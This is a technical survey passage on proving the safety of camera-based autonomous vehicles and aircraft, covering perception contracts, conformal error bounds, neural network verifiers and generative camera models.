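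A contract is useful as a test specification because a tester can check a single image against it without driving the car. It can also reveal errors that are harmless during a particular test. In one example, LaneNet detected only two lanes on a three-lane road and placed the car in the wrong one. The resulting steering command preserved the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed. A test that only checked whether the car stayed safe could have passed at low speed, but the estimate violated the contract, which covered a range of speeds.

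Testers need to know the true position to check a contract, which requires a simulator or a vehicle with extra sensors. Mitra and colleagues explain in their survey that neural network verification tools cannot do this check, because a contract relates the estimate to the true state behind an image and not to the image's pixels. The flexible contracts are also harder to write by hand, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could do it, although people can interpret the finished formulas.

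### Finding the conditions in which a landing system works

If no contract both covers the network's errors and keeps the system safe, engineers can restrict the conditions in which the system operates. According to the survey, the group did this for automatic landing. They started with a wide range of conditions, built a contract from images and used it to check whether the landing was safe. If the check failed, they removed some conditions and repeated the process. They always kept one set of normal conditions, so the search could still succeed if the system worked in at least those conditions.

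Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend this procedure from safety to stability. An operating design domain is the range of conditions for which engineers approve a system. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the aircraft is from its planned path, and stability requires V to keep falling until the aircraft is close to that path. A Lyapunov perception contract M must satisfy two conditions:

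- Conformance: the network's estimate lies in M(x) for every state x and every permitted environment.
- Correctness: V decreases outside the target region, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

The aircraft in the case study begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 metres, and descends at 3 degrees. A network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to give the aircraft's position. Other sensors supply its orientation. The target is to bring the aircraft within 3.6 metres of the planned path.

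In one set of tests, the researchers varied the brightness and the angle of the sun in a simulator, and in another they varied the brightness and the amount of snow in Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare. For both, the algorithm found a contract and a set of conditions in which the modelled landing is stable. These sets of conditions are not convex, so separate limits on each factor cannot describe them exactly. For example, whether a sun angle is acceptable may depend on the brightness.

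The stability proof requires perfect conformance, but the algorithm only aims for a chosen rate, such as 99 per cent of images. It uses

n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

images, where ε is the permitted gap between the measured and true rates. A gap of 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence requires about 23,000 images. The algorithm then fits both the centre and the radius of the set to these images and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the same data. The inequality assumes a set chosen independently of the test images, so the stated confidence needs either new images or a further correction for the fitting. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting a separate test set.

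The landing result has the same limitation as the lane-keeping one. Without perfect conformance, some estimates may fall outside the contract, and the proof does not cover what the aircraft does after such an estimate.

### Correcting estimates during operation

During operation the true state is unknown, so the car cannot check whether an estimate satisfies its contract. It can instead work backwards from the estimate to the states that could have produced it:

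M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

Mitra and co-authors (2023) had already used a learned set of this kind to land a quadcopter. Miao and colleagues use one to correct the perception of a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. The correction selects the riskiest state in the set, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. For example, if an estimate is compatible with a gap of 16 to 25 metres to the vehicle ahead, the controller acts as if the gap were 16 metres.

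Their safety theorem requires that M⁻¹ always contain the true state and that any command safe in a riskier state also be safe in a less risky one. The second requirement is plausible for braking, because braking hard enough for a short gap is usually enough for a longer one. It is harder to satisfy for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane and a car near the right edge may be at equal risk but need opposite commands.

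The researchers trained a second neural network to produce the set of possible states, using about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, instead of inverting a verified contract. They tested the correction in CARLA in 54 scenarios, which combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception the car was safe in all 54, but with the real perception system it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the car took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception.

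On new data, the learned set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. Each controller was tested in 15 bad-weather scenarios, and the correction restored safety in all 15 with a simple geometric controller, 12 with the Stanley controller and six with pure pursuit. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to states outside the learned set. All three controllers used the same perception system and the same learned set, so one could not have predicted from the 91.2 per cent rate how often each would keep the car safe.

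## Error bounds that hold with a stated probability

The success rates in the lane-keeping studies are for single estimates, but a safety claim concerns a whole run. An error bound can support such a claim if it has a known probability of holding throughout the run. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds with conformal prediction, a statistical method, and uses them in an ordinary worst-case analysis. Its test case is a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley.

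### Ranking past errors

Suppose engineers have measured a network's error on n occasions that played no part in its training, and want a bound on the next error. Conformal prediction tells them to sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted chance that the next error exceeds the bound and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration errors and α = 0.05, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest error.

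The method assumes that the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It lies at or below the 190th smallest old error if it takes one of the first 190 places, which has probability 190/200, or 95 per cent. This probability is called the bound's coverage. The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or how the network works.

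The method gives no finite bound if n is too small, because k is then larger than n. The smallest usable n is 1/α − 1, which is 19 for a coverage of 95 per cent and 999 for 99.9 per cent.

### From coverage to a claim about a run

Suppose an error bound holds at every step of a run with probability at least 1 − ε, and a worst-case reachability computation has shown that every run whose errors stay within the bound is safe. An unsafe run must then contain at least one error outside the bound, so

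Pr(unsafe run) ≤ Pr(some error exceeds the bound) ≤ ε.

The one-dimensional car from the lane-keeping example stays in its lane if its perception error never exceeds 0.8 metres. Suppose engineers record 199 runs, note the largest error in each, and find that the 190th smallest of these is 0.7 metres. The chance that the car leaves its lane during a new run of the same length is then at most 5 per cent, provided the wind stays within its limit. The real chance may be much lower, because many runs with an error above 0.7 metres end safely.

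This is a probabilistic claim, although the reachability computation treats every error within the bound as possible and assigns no probabilities. In up to 5 per cent of runs, the car can enter states outside the resulting reachable sets. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the similar point that conformal sets in general need not be close to the full reachable set.

The 95 per cent that Waite and colleagues call a confidence level is actually a coverage probability. It accounts for the chance that the next run goes wrong as well as for how reliable the data are.

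### The cost of a long run

Engineers could also compute a separate bound for each step and combine them with the union bound. For 95 per cent coverage over 50 steps, each step's bound may fail with probability at most 0.05/50 = 0.001. This requires at least 999 calibration runs, and with exactly 999, each bound equals the largest calibration error at that step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) offers the union bound as one way to handle errors whose correlation across the steps of a run is unknown.

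Engineers can instead give each run a single score, such as its largest error. Frames within a run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before, but whole runs are exchangeable if recorded independently under the same conditions. With 999 runs, the bound is now the 950th smallest score, and the 49 worst runs no longer affect its size. The minimum number of runs is 19, regardless of the horizon.

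A single largest error has a drawback when errors grow during a run, because the late errors then set the bound for the early steps too. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, therefore use a weighted maximum,

R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t. If C is the conformal bound on R, the bound at step t is C/w_t, so a small weight allows a large error. An optimisation program chooses the weights on one set of runs, and a second set supplies C. The two sets must be separate, because scores that helped to choose the weights are not exchangeable with the score of a new run.

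When each whole run gets a single score, the minimum number of runs does not grow with the horizon, but it still grows as the allowed failure probability shrinks. Bounding the failure probability at one in a million takes at least 999,999 independent runs.

### Bounds that depend on where the car is

The car in the valley, a standard benchmark called mountain car, has too weak an engine to drive straight up the right-hand hill. It first has to back up the left-hand hill to gain speed. Its motion follows

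p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k,  v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.0015 u_k − 0.0025 cos(3p_k),

where p is position, from −1.2 to 0.6, v is velocity and u is thrust. One network estimates the position from a grey-scale picture and another chooses the thrust. The controller receives the true velocity, because a single picture does not show it.

The researchers trained the perception network on pictures with varying contrast and then blurred the pictures in operation, which made its errors much larger in some parts of the valley than in others. Time-based bounds handle this poorly. Suppose the error can be as large as 0.10 on one stretch of track but is at most 0.02 elsewhere, and different runs reach that stretch at different times between steps 30 and 60. A time-based bound may have to allow 0.10 throughout those steps, even for a car that is elsewhere, whereas a position-based bound allows it only while the reachable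 set overlaps the stretch. The smaller allowance keeps the set narrow, which leaves less uncertainty to spread in later steps.

Waite and colleagues divide the valley into M regions and score each run by its largest error in each region. They then apply the union bound across regions instead of steps. With seven regions and the permitted 5 per cent split equally among them, a region's bound needs at least 139 runs, whereas separate bounds for all 90 steps would need 1,799. They had 1,500 runs for this purpose, so the step-by-step method would have given no finite bound.

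A genetic algorithm chooses the borders of the regions. It starts with random borders, keeps the better half of the candidates, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. It minimises a sum of the regions' error bounds, with more weight on regions that the car visits often and on early steps, because early uncertainty has longer to grow. The algorithm used 500 runs, none of which helped set the final bounds.

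*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (December 2025), by the same group, extends the method to regions in several dimensions. This version can also divide the 5 per cent unequally, giving more of it to regions where that reduces the bound most.

### Measured gains

The December study compared the regions with the time-based method of Cleaveland and colleagues. The table gives the results for mountain car with equal shares for all regions. Sizes are in units of position, and test coverage is the fraction of 2,000 new runs whose errors stayed within the bounds.

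| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Total over 90 steps | Test coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, best of four | 0.177 | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| 2 regions | 0.456 | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 h |
| 4 regions | 0.168 | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 h |
| 7 regions | 0.115 | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 h |

Seven regions reduced the largest set by 35 per cent and the total by 21 per cent. In the February study the largest set shrank by about half, from 0.225 to 0.115, partly because it was compared with a time-based method that had used only 100 runs to choose its weights. That method did better with 200 runs. The placement of the borders also matters. In February, seven equal regions gave a largest set of 0.203, and a single bound for the whole valley gave 0.939, more than half the length of the track. With seven regions, dividing the 5 per cent unequally made little difference.

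The regions increase computing time because a reachable set that overlaps two regions splits into two branches, and the verifier has to analyze both. The December study limits the number of branches by merging similar ones into a larger set that contains them all. Merging keeps the result sound but makes it looser.

The second case study is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser distance measurements. Here the gain was small. The best regions gave reachable sets with a total area of 2.456 square metres, against 2.469 for the best time-based bounds, and the verified distance from the walls rose from about 20 centimetres to 21. Most of the branching came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. With at most 25 branches per step, the computation took 49 hours and verified a distance of 9 centimetres. Raising the limit to 100 branches increased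 the time to 109 hours and the distance to 21 centimetres, and allowing more branches did not increase the distance further.

The racing result is the more direct safety claim. The car has at least a 95 per cent probability of staying about 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds. The claim assumes that the equations of motion are exact, but they leave out slipping and friction.

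### What the 95 per cent averages over

The coverage is an average over starting positions. The mountain car runs started at random between −0.55 and −0.45, and the guarantee would still hold if every run from one twentieth of that range failed and no others did. The February study computed its table of reachable sets only for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of the range. If all the permitted failures fell within that fifth, a run starting there would have a 25 per cent chance of leaving its reachable sets. Nothing in the data suggests this, but the 95 per cent guarantee does not rule it out. Engineers could avoid the problem by calibrating only on runs that start in the narrower range. About 300 of the 1,500 runs would qualify, enough for seven regions.

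The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that the true coverage of a particular bound varies from one set to another. With 199 calibration errors, about one set in 20 gives a bound whose true coverage is below 92 per cent. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) contrasts this average coverage with guarantees that hold, at a stated confidence level, for the bound obtained from a particular calibration set.

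The stronger guarantee requires a larger bound. A formula in Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, replaces α with

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

for a confidence level of 1 − δ, and takes the error at position n times one minus this value, rounded up. For 95 per cent confidence in 95 per cent coverage with 1,500 runs, the bound moves from the 1,426th smallest score to the 1,473rd. With fewer than 600 runs, the formula gives no bound at these levels.

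Finally, the coverage applies only to the conditions of the calibration runs. The December study blurred the pictures in its calibration and test runs in the same way, so it did not test the conformal bound under distribution shift. The study presents the blurred pictures as such a test, but they are a shift only from the network's training data. The test shows that the method can handle a network outside its training conditions if engineers calibrate the method in the new conditions.

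### Learned sets that contain the truth

An inverse perception contract takes an estimate and gives a set that should contain the true value, like the sets that Miao and colleagues used to correct a car's perception. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a neural network to produce such sets for a quadcopter that must land on a small pad.

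The network takes the quadcopter's state and the estimated position of the pad, and returns the centre and shape of an ellipsoid. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position or are large. The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid is at most 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. Otherwise it flies to a new point and measures again.

The quadcopter landed safely in all ten trials with the learned sets, but failed in nine of ten when it relied on each estimate without a set. On new measurements, the ellipsoid missed the true position 0.19 per cent of the time. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, the miss rate rose to 11.05 per cent.

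A theorem in the paper bounds the true miss rate by the training loss plus two further terms, one of which is 12(L/a)√(p/N). Here p is the number of network parameters, N is the number of training samples, L measures how sensitive the output is to the parameters, and a is a constant from training. The network has roughly 11,000 parameters and was trained on 5,000 samples, so this term exceeds 1 unless L/a is below about 0.06, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The measured miss rate is therefore better evidence than the theorem. Conformal prediction could supply a usable guarantee. Engineers would measure how much each ellipsoid must grow to contain the true value on held-out data, then enlarge all ellipsoids by the appropriate quantile of those growth factors.

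Even a correct overall miss rate would not give the chance of a bad landing, because the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small. If one measurement in ten gave a small enough ellipsoid and all the misses were among these, the miss rate at landing would be 1.9 per cent rather than 0.19 per cent. The ten safe landings are too few to show that the failure rate is low, since they are compatible with a rate of up to 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

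### When the bound changes the behaviour

When a controller uses an error bound, the bound changes the controller's actions, which lead to different states where the errors may be larger. Waite and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the controller and collecting all calibration runs with it. They leave calibrating with data from another controller to future work. If engineers adjust the controller because the reachable sets are too large, the old runs no longer support the bound.

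Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an extreme example, with errors in a model of motion instead of perception. A system starts at a random x between 0 and 1 and is safe while x is not negative. In the model, a positive command increases x, but in reality it decreases x. During calibration the controller always gives the command −0.3, so x grows and every run is safe. The engineers compute a 90 per cent bound on the model's error, about 1.34, and build it into a new controller as a safety margin. To keep that margin, the new controller gives a large positive command, which drives x below zero. Every run is now unsafe, and the model's error always exceeds the bound.

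Their remedy is to change the controller gradually and recalibrate after each change. The next bound must be at least the current conformal bound plus a limit on how much the change of controller can increase the error:

r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old|.

Here q is the bound from the latest runs, r is the margin built into the controller, and κ limits the increase in error per unit of change in the margin. If r_old is 0.5, q is 0.6 and κ is 0.2, the new margin must be at least 0.625. The guarantee depends on a valid κ. The researchers derive one from limits on how sharply the motion and the controller can respond, but this κ grows exponentially with the horizon, so it may be too large to be useful for long runs.

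Other road users can cause the same problem. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers vehicles and other agents that react to the controlled machine. When the machine keeps a larger distance, they behave differently, so predictions calibrated on their earlier behaviour may fail.

### Replies to shifted data

If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration data. For example, if 10 per cent of the calibration runs took place at dusk but half of future runs will, each dusk run counts as five runs and each daytime run as a little over half a run. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this method, weighted conformal prediction, which keeps the stated coverage if the weights are right. The weights are easy to find for a single known factor such as the time of day. For images, they require the ratio of two probability densities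 over thousands of pixels, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) names the difficulty of evaluating such quantities as a main obstacle to practical use.

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no weights. It raises the bound after an error exceeds it and lowers the bound after a period without such errors. Its guarantee applies to the long-run average, so it allows a cluster of large errors just after conditions change, when a crash is most likely. It also needs the true error during operation. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026) notes that this is typically unavailable on real hardware, and instead measures how far the predicted next observation is from the one perception returns. This measurement can miss a constant error. For example, if a camera places a car 0.3 metres too far left in every frame, the prediction and the next observation may shift together and still agree.

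A third method enlarges the bound enough to cover every shift up to a chosen size. This gives a guarantee before the machine enters service, even though no one knows which shift will occur. However, someone has to justify the chosen size without relying on the calibration runs, because they all come from before the shift.

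## Checking the network itself on images produced by a camera model

The abstractions so far replace the network with something simpler, such as a table of error rates or a bound on the error. They all rely on how the network performed on a sample of images, except for the TaxiNet model that allows any report. The alternative is to keep the network and model only the camera. A program called a neural network verifier can then calculate what the network does on every image the camera model can produce, including images nobody has tested.

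### How a verifier bounds a network

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(−x),  y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so y is the absolute value of x. If x lies between −1 and 1, y lies between 0 and 1. The simplest verification method computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. It gives h₁ and h₂ each a range of 0 to 1, and therefore gives y a range of 0 to 2. This range is sound but too wide, because h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is 1 only when x is −1.

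Splitting the input range at 0 removes the slack. For negative x, h₁ is always 0, and for positive x, h₂ is always 0, so y is at most 1 in both parts. Splitting at 0.2 instead leaves some slack, because h₁ can reach 0.2 and h₂ can reach 1 in the left part, so the bound there is 1.2. Verifiers keep splitting until the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the property holds, a method known as branch and bound. They can split the range of an input or the sign of the value that enters a neuron, which are equivalent in this small network.

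A better method bounds each neuron by straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, the exact upper limit, without splitting. The lower limit depends on which lines are chosen. Using x for h₁ and 0 for h₂ gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1, while using 0 for both gives y ≥ 0. The best current verifiers search for good slopes and combine this with splitting.

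### What verifiers can do in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests these tools every year. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. Within a time limit, the tool must prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or find an input that violates it. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. The table gives the winner's results on six groups of problems.

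| Networks | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Generators of road images, up to 68 million parameters | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Six smaller classifiers, problems chosen to be hard | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
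| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone does not make a network hard to verify. Some problems for the largest classifier allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves few signs undecided inside the network. Splitting is often essential. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved only 14 of the 59 true properties of the taxiing network, while nine other tools solved all 60 problems.

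Verifiers are also programs and can give wrong answers. The competition counted one answer from the winner as incorrect, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that others can check.

These problems mostly concern a single pass through a network. A closed-loop proof requires such a calculation at every step, for every state the machine may have reached, and a camera model that maps those states to images.

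### Cameras built from geometry

Engineers can calculate the image a camera produces of an object of known shape. In the standard pinhole model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the middle of the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a point on a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears 20 pixels from the middle when it is 1,000 metres ahead and 25 pixels when it is 800 metres ahead.

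For an aircraft anywhere between those distances, five pixels in that row may show either runway or grass. An interval image records this by giving each pixel a lowest and a highest value. This is sound but includes images the camera could never take. Five black-or-white pixels allow 32 patterns, but a single moving edge can produce only six of them. Other methods avoid these impossible images by dividing space into regions within which the image does not change, so that one image represents each region.

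According to Geng and colleagues, geometric methods work well in structured settings such as runway landing and lane keeping, but poorly in less structured ones. A formula for a runway's edges does not describe skid marks or shadows.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use geometry to train and certify a network at the same time. They describe a flat object, such as a stop sign or runway marking, as a set of polygons. A fixed sequence of calculations projects the corners onto the camera sensor, finds the pixels inside each polygon and combines them into a black-and-white picture. The calculations have the form of a neural network, but all their parameters are set by the camera's specifications and the object's shape rather than learned from data.

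The result is a limit on the error in the camera's estimated position and orientation. The lane-keeping proofs had to assume such a limit or estimate it from images. The limit holds if the object is fully visible, positions that produce the same picture lie close together, and the real picture differs from the calculated one by at most a fixed amount of pixel noise. Santa Cruz and colleagues also tested the method on real images of a traffic sign from an event camera, which records changes in brightness, and report errors consistent with the certified limit.

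### A learned camera for the taxiing aircraft

Where no formula describes the scene, a neural network can learn to generate images of it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a small version of the taxiing network that takes 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images as input. They collected 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from the originals.

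The generator G takes the aircraft's state s (its position and heading) and two hidden inputs z, which account for differences between pictures of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining G to the taxiing network h gives a single network, h(G(s, z)), with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Verification tools could not handle the original generator's design, so the researchers first trained a simpler generator to imitate it.

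The proof then has three steps:

1. Divide positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that any state in the cell and any permitted z can produce.
3. Use these angles and the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft can enter next, and repeat.

An aircraft that starts within 10 metres of the centre line, pointing at most 10 degrees away from it, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The reachable set then stops changing, so the aircraft stays in that region however long the run lasts. The analysis is inconclusive for cells near the runway's edge in which the aircraft points outwards and probably has no room to turn back.

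This is a worst-case result, but it succeeds where the worst-case model of TaxiNet failed after two wrong reports. That model allowed any report in any state, whereas here the network can make only the errors that some generated image causes.

The proof covers only some of the images the generator can produce. During training, each of the two hidden inputs in z varied uniformly between −1 and 1. The generator often produced flawed images near the ends of that range, so Katz and colleagues restricted the proof to values between −0.8 and 0.8. This did not noticeably worsen the match with the simulator's images. The restricted range contains 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the training draws. If z were drawn afresh for each of 16 steering decisions, one per second, fewer than one run in 1,000 would stay within that range throughout, though leaving it would not necessarily cause a failure.

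In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) replaced the joined network with a set of linear formulas, each valid in one region and surrounded by a band of uncertainty. The 60 taxiing problems at VNN-COMP test whether the network stays within such bands. Proving that it does shows that the simpler model is sound for all the generated pictures. For lane keeping, Hsieh and colleagues also used linear formulas, but could only measure how often the network stayed inside the set around them.

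### Longer runs and more complex scenes

Bounding each part of the loop separately loses information. Suppose a car's offset s lies between −1 and 1 metre and its controller removes half of it. The correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, so combining the two ranges as if they were independent puts the next offset between −1.5 and 1.5 metres. A verifier that treats the whole step, s − 0.5s, as one network finds the true range, −0.5 to 0.5 metres. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak applied this idea by joining the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network and unrolling several steps so that the verifier could bound them together.

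Their main new test involved a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. With a grey-scale generator, their method left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. Two later projects tried to make the camera model itself easier to verify.

Geng and colleagues removed the hidden inputs, so their deterministic world model generates exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state. Training penalises differences from the original image, especially in pixels that affect the controller. To find those pixels, the researchers blanked out one patch at a time and measured how much the controller's action changed. Training also penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and original images.

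The tests covered a braking car and three standard control exercises over a horizon of 20 steps, which is two seconds of braking or 0.4 seconds of balancing a pole on a cart. The model's images were more accurate than a GAN's, and the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Within a fixed computing time, the verifier left 8 per cent of the starting states undecided for the pole, 1 per cent for the car in the valley and 56 per cent for the braking car. Depending on the system, the images and the network together caused an average of 67 to 78 per cent of the remaining looseness in the bounds, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For the smallest sets of starting states, the equations of motion caused 38 to 64 per cent.

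Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes cameras hard to verify. The proof then covers only one lighting condition, so part of the gain in precision comes from proving a narrower claim. This is reasonable in the three exercises because the simulator also draws one image per state, and a GAN's latent inputs only add images that never occur. On a real road, the same state can produce many different images, and the proof doesn't show whether the system is safe across them.

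A stochastic world model published in September 2026 keeps hidden inputs but gives them a physical meaning. For colour pictures of the braking scene, the only hidden input is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the shapes in the picture, and the sun's height adjusts the brightness and colours. A proof using this model therefore covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name, whereas a range of GAN inputs corresponds to no known set of conditions. The model has about 29,000 parameters, against 3.9 million for the corresponding GAN, and trains in about 30 seconds.

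The horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. The table gives the number of cells in each category.

| Camera model | Verification by | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

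Much of the improvement came from working backwards. The verifier computes the states from which a crash is still possible and shows that the car cannot be in any of them. This method accounted for 3,774 of the safe cells in the grey version and 4,216 in the colour version. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided colour cells.

The verifier found crashes in about 35 per cent of the grid cells, but most of these crashes are unavoidable. Full braking decelerates this car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By the same formula, no controller could stop the car in time from about 32 per cent of the grid.

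The model lets the sun's height change at every step, in ways the real sun's cannot. A proof that holds for all sequences of heights still covers those in which the height stays constant. But a crash found in the model might depend on unrealistic changes in the sun's height.

Verification also restricts the choice of network. For the colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original distance-estimating network with a convolutional one, because verifiers handle the original's attention layers poorly. In 10 GPU-hours they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the convolutional one.

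### One generator, two kinds of claim

A generator does not commit the engineer to a worst-case claim. If Z is the permitted range of the hidden inputs, the worst-case abstraction is

M(s) = { h(G(s, z)) : z in Z }.

If the hidden inputs follow a probability distribution instead, the same two networks give the probability of each estimate:

α(s, ŝ) = Pr( h(G(s, z)) = ŝ ).

The one-dimensional car stays in its lane as long as its perception error is at most 0.8 metres. Suppose its camera model has one hidden input z, the strength of the glare from 0 to 1, and the network's error is ReLU(2z − 1) metres. The error is zero up to z = 0.5 and rises to 1 metre at z = 1. The safety proof fails if Z includes all values of z. If Z stops at 0.9, the proof succeeds but does not cover stronger glare. If z is uniform between 0 and 1, the error exceeds 0.8 metres with probability 0.1. As in the cart example,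 the risk over a whole run also depends on how long the glare lasts.

The worst-case claim requires a generator that can produce every kind of picture the camera can take, and the probabilistic claim also requires it to produce each kind as often as the camera does. If centre-line dashes appear in half of the real pictures but in only 5 per cent of the generated ones, the worst-case proof may still be valid, but the probabilities are wrong. Engineers choose the distribution of a GAN's z for training rather than measuring it in the world, but they could obtain a distribution for the sun's height from the place and the operating hours.

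### Guaranteed bounds on a probability

Engineers usually estimate such probabilities by drawing samples, which gives a result with a confidence level. A verifier can instead compute guaranteed bounds on the probability, given the input distribution. It divides the inputs into pieces and tries to prove each piece entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability of safety is at least the total probability of the safe pieces, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe pieces.

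In the small network from the start of this section, let x be uniform between −1 and 1 and let the requirement be y ≤ 0.8. The true probability of meeting it is 0.8. Pieces of equal width give these limits:

| Width of each piece | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |

Only the pieces that contain 0.8 or −0.8 remain undecided, so only those need splitting. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to estimate where safe inputs border unsafe ones, and place the splits there. A verifier then checks every piece, so a misleading sample makes the calculation slower but not unsound.

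On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs, the gap between the lower and upper limits on the probability of safety was between 0.015 and 0.076 after at most six and a half minutes of parallel computing. For one network, the limits were 0.985 and 1, which guarantees a failure rate of at most 1.5 per cent but cannot show that the rate is lower. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. The method is therefore more promising for a network joined to a generator, which together may have only four inputs, than for a network that takes the thousands of pixels in a picture directly.

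Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split neurons instead of inputs. In the small network, one split on the sign of x is enough, because y is then a linear function of x on each side. Each side contributes exactly 0.4 to the probability of meeting the requirement, for a total of 0.8. They prove that the method eventually settles any such question for ReLU networks, and report that it outperforms earlier methods when the network has many inputs. The probabilities are easy to compute if the inputs follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, the method may need random sampling, which brings back sampling error.

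With a generator, either method could bound each entry of a confusion matrix, and an interval model like the one for emergency braking could use those bounds. The bounds would have no sampling error from test images, but they would not account for any error in the generator or in the distribution of its hidden inputs.

### How closely generated images match real ones

The most common objection to these proofs, which all the research groups acknowledge, is that they are about generated images. A worst-case proof requires only that, for every real image, some permitted z leads the network to the same estimate. The generator can therefore draw clouds wrongly if the network ignores them. But the published measurements are averages or samples, so they don't establish that the condition holds for every image.

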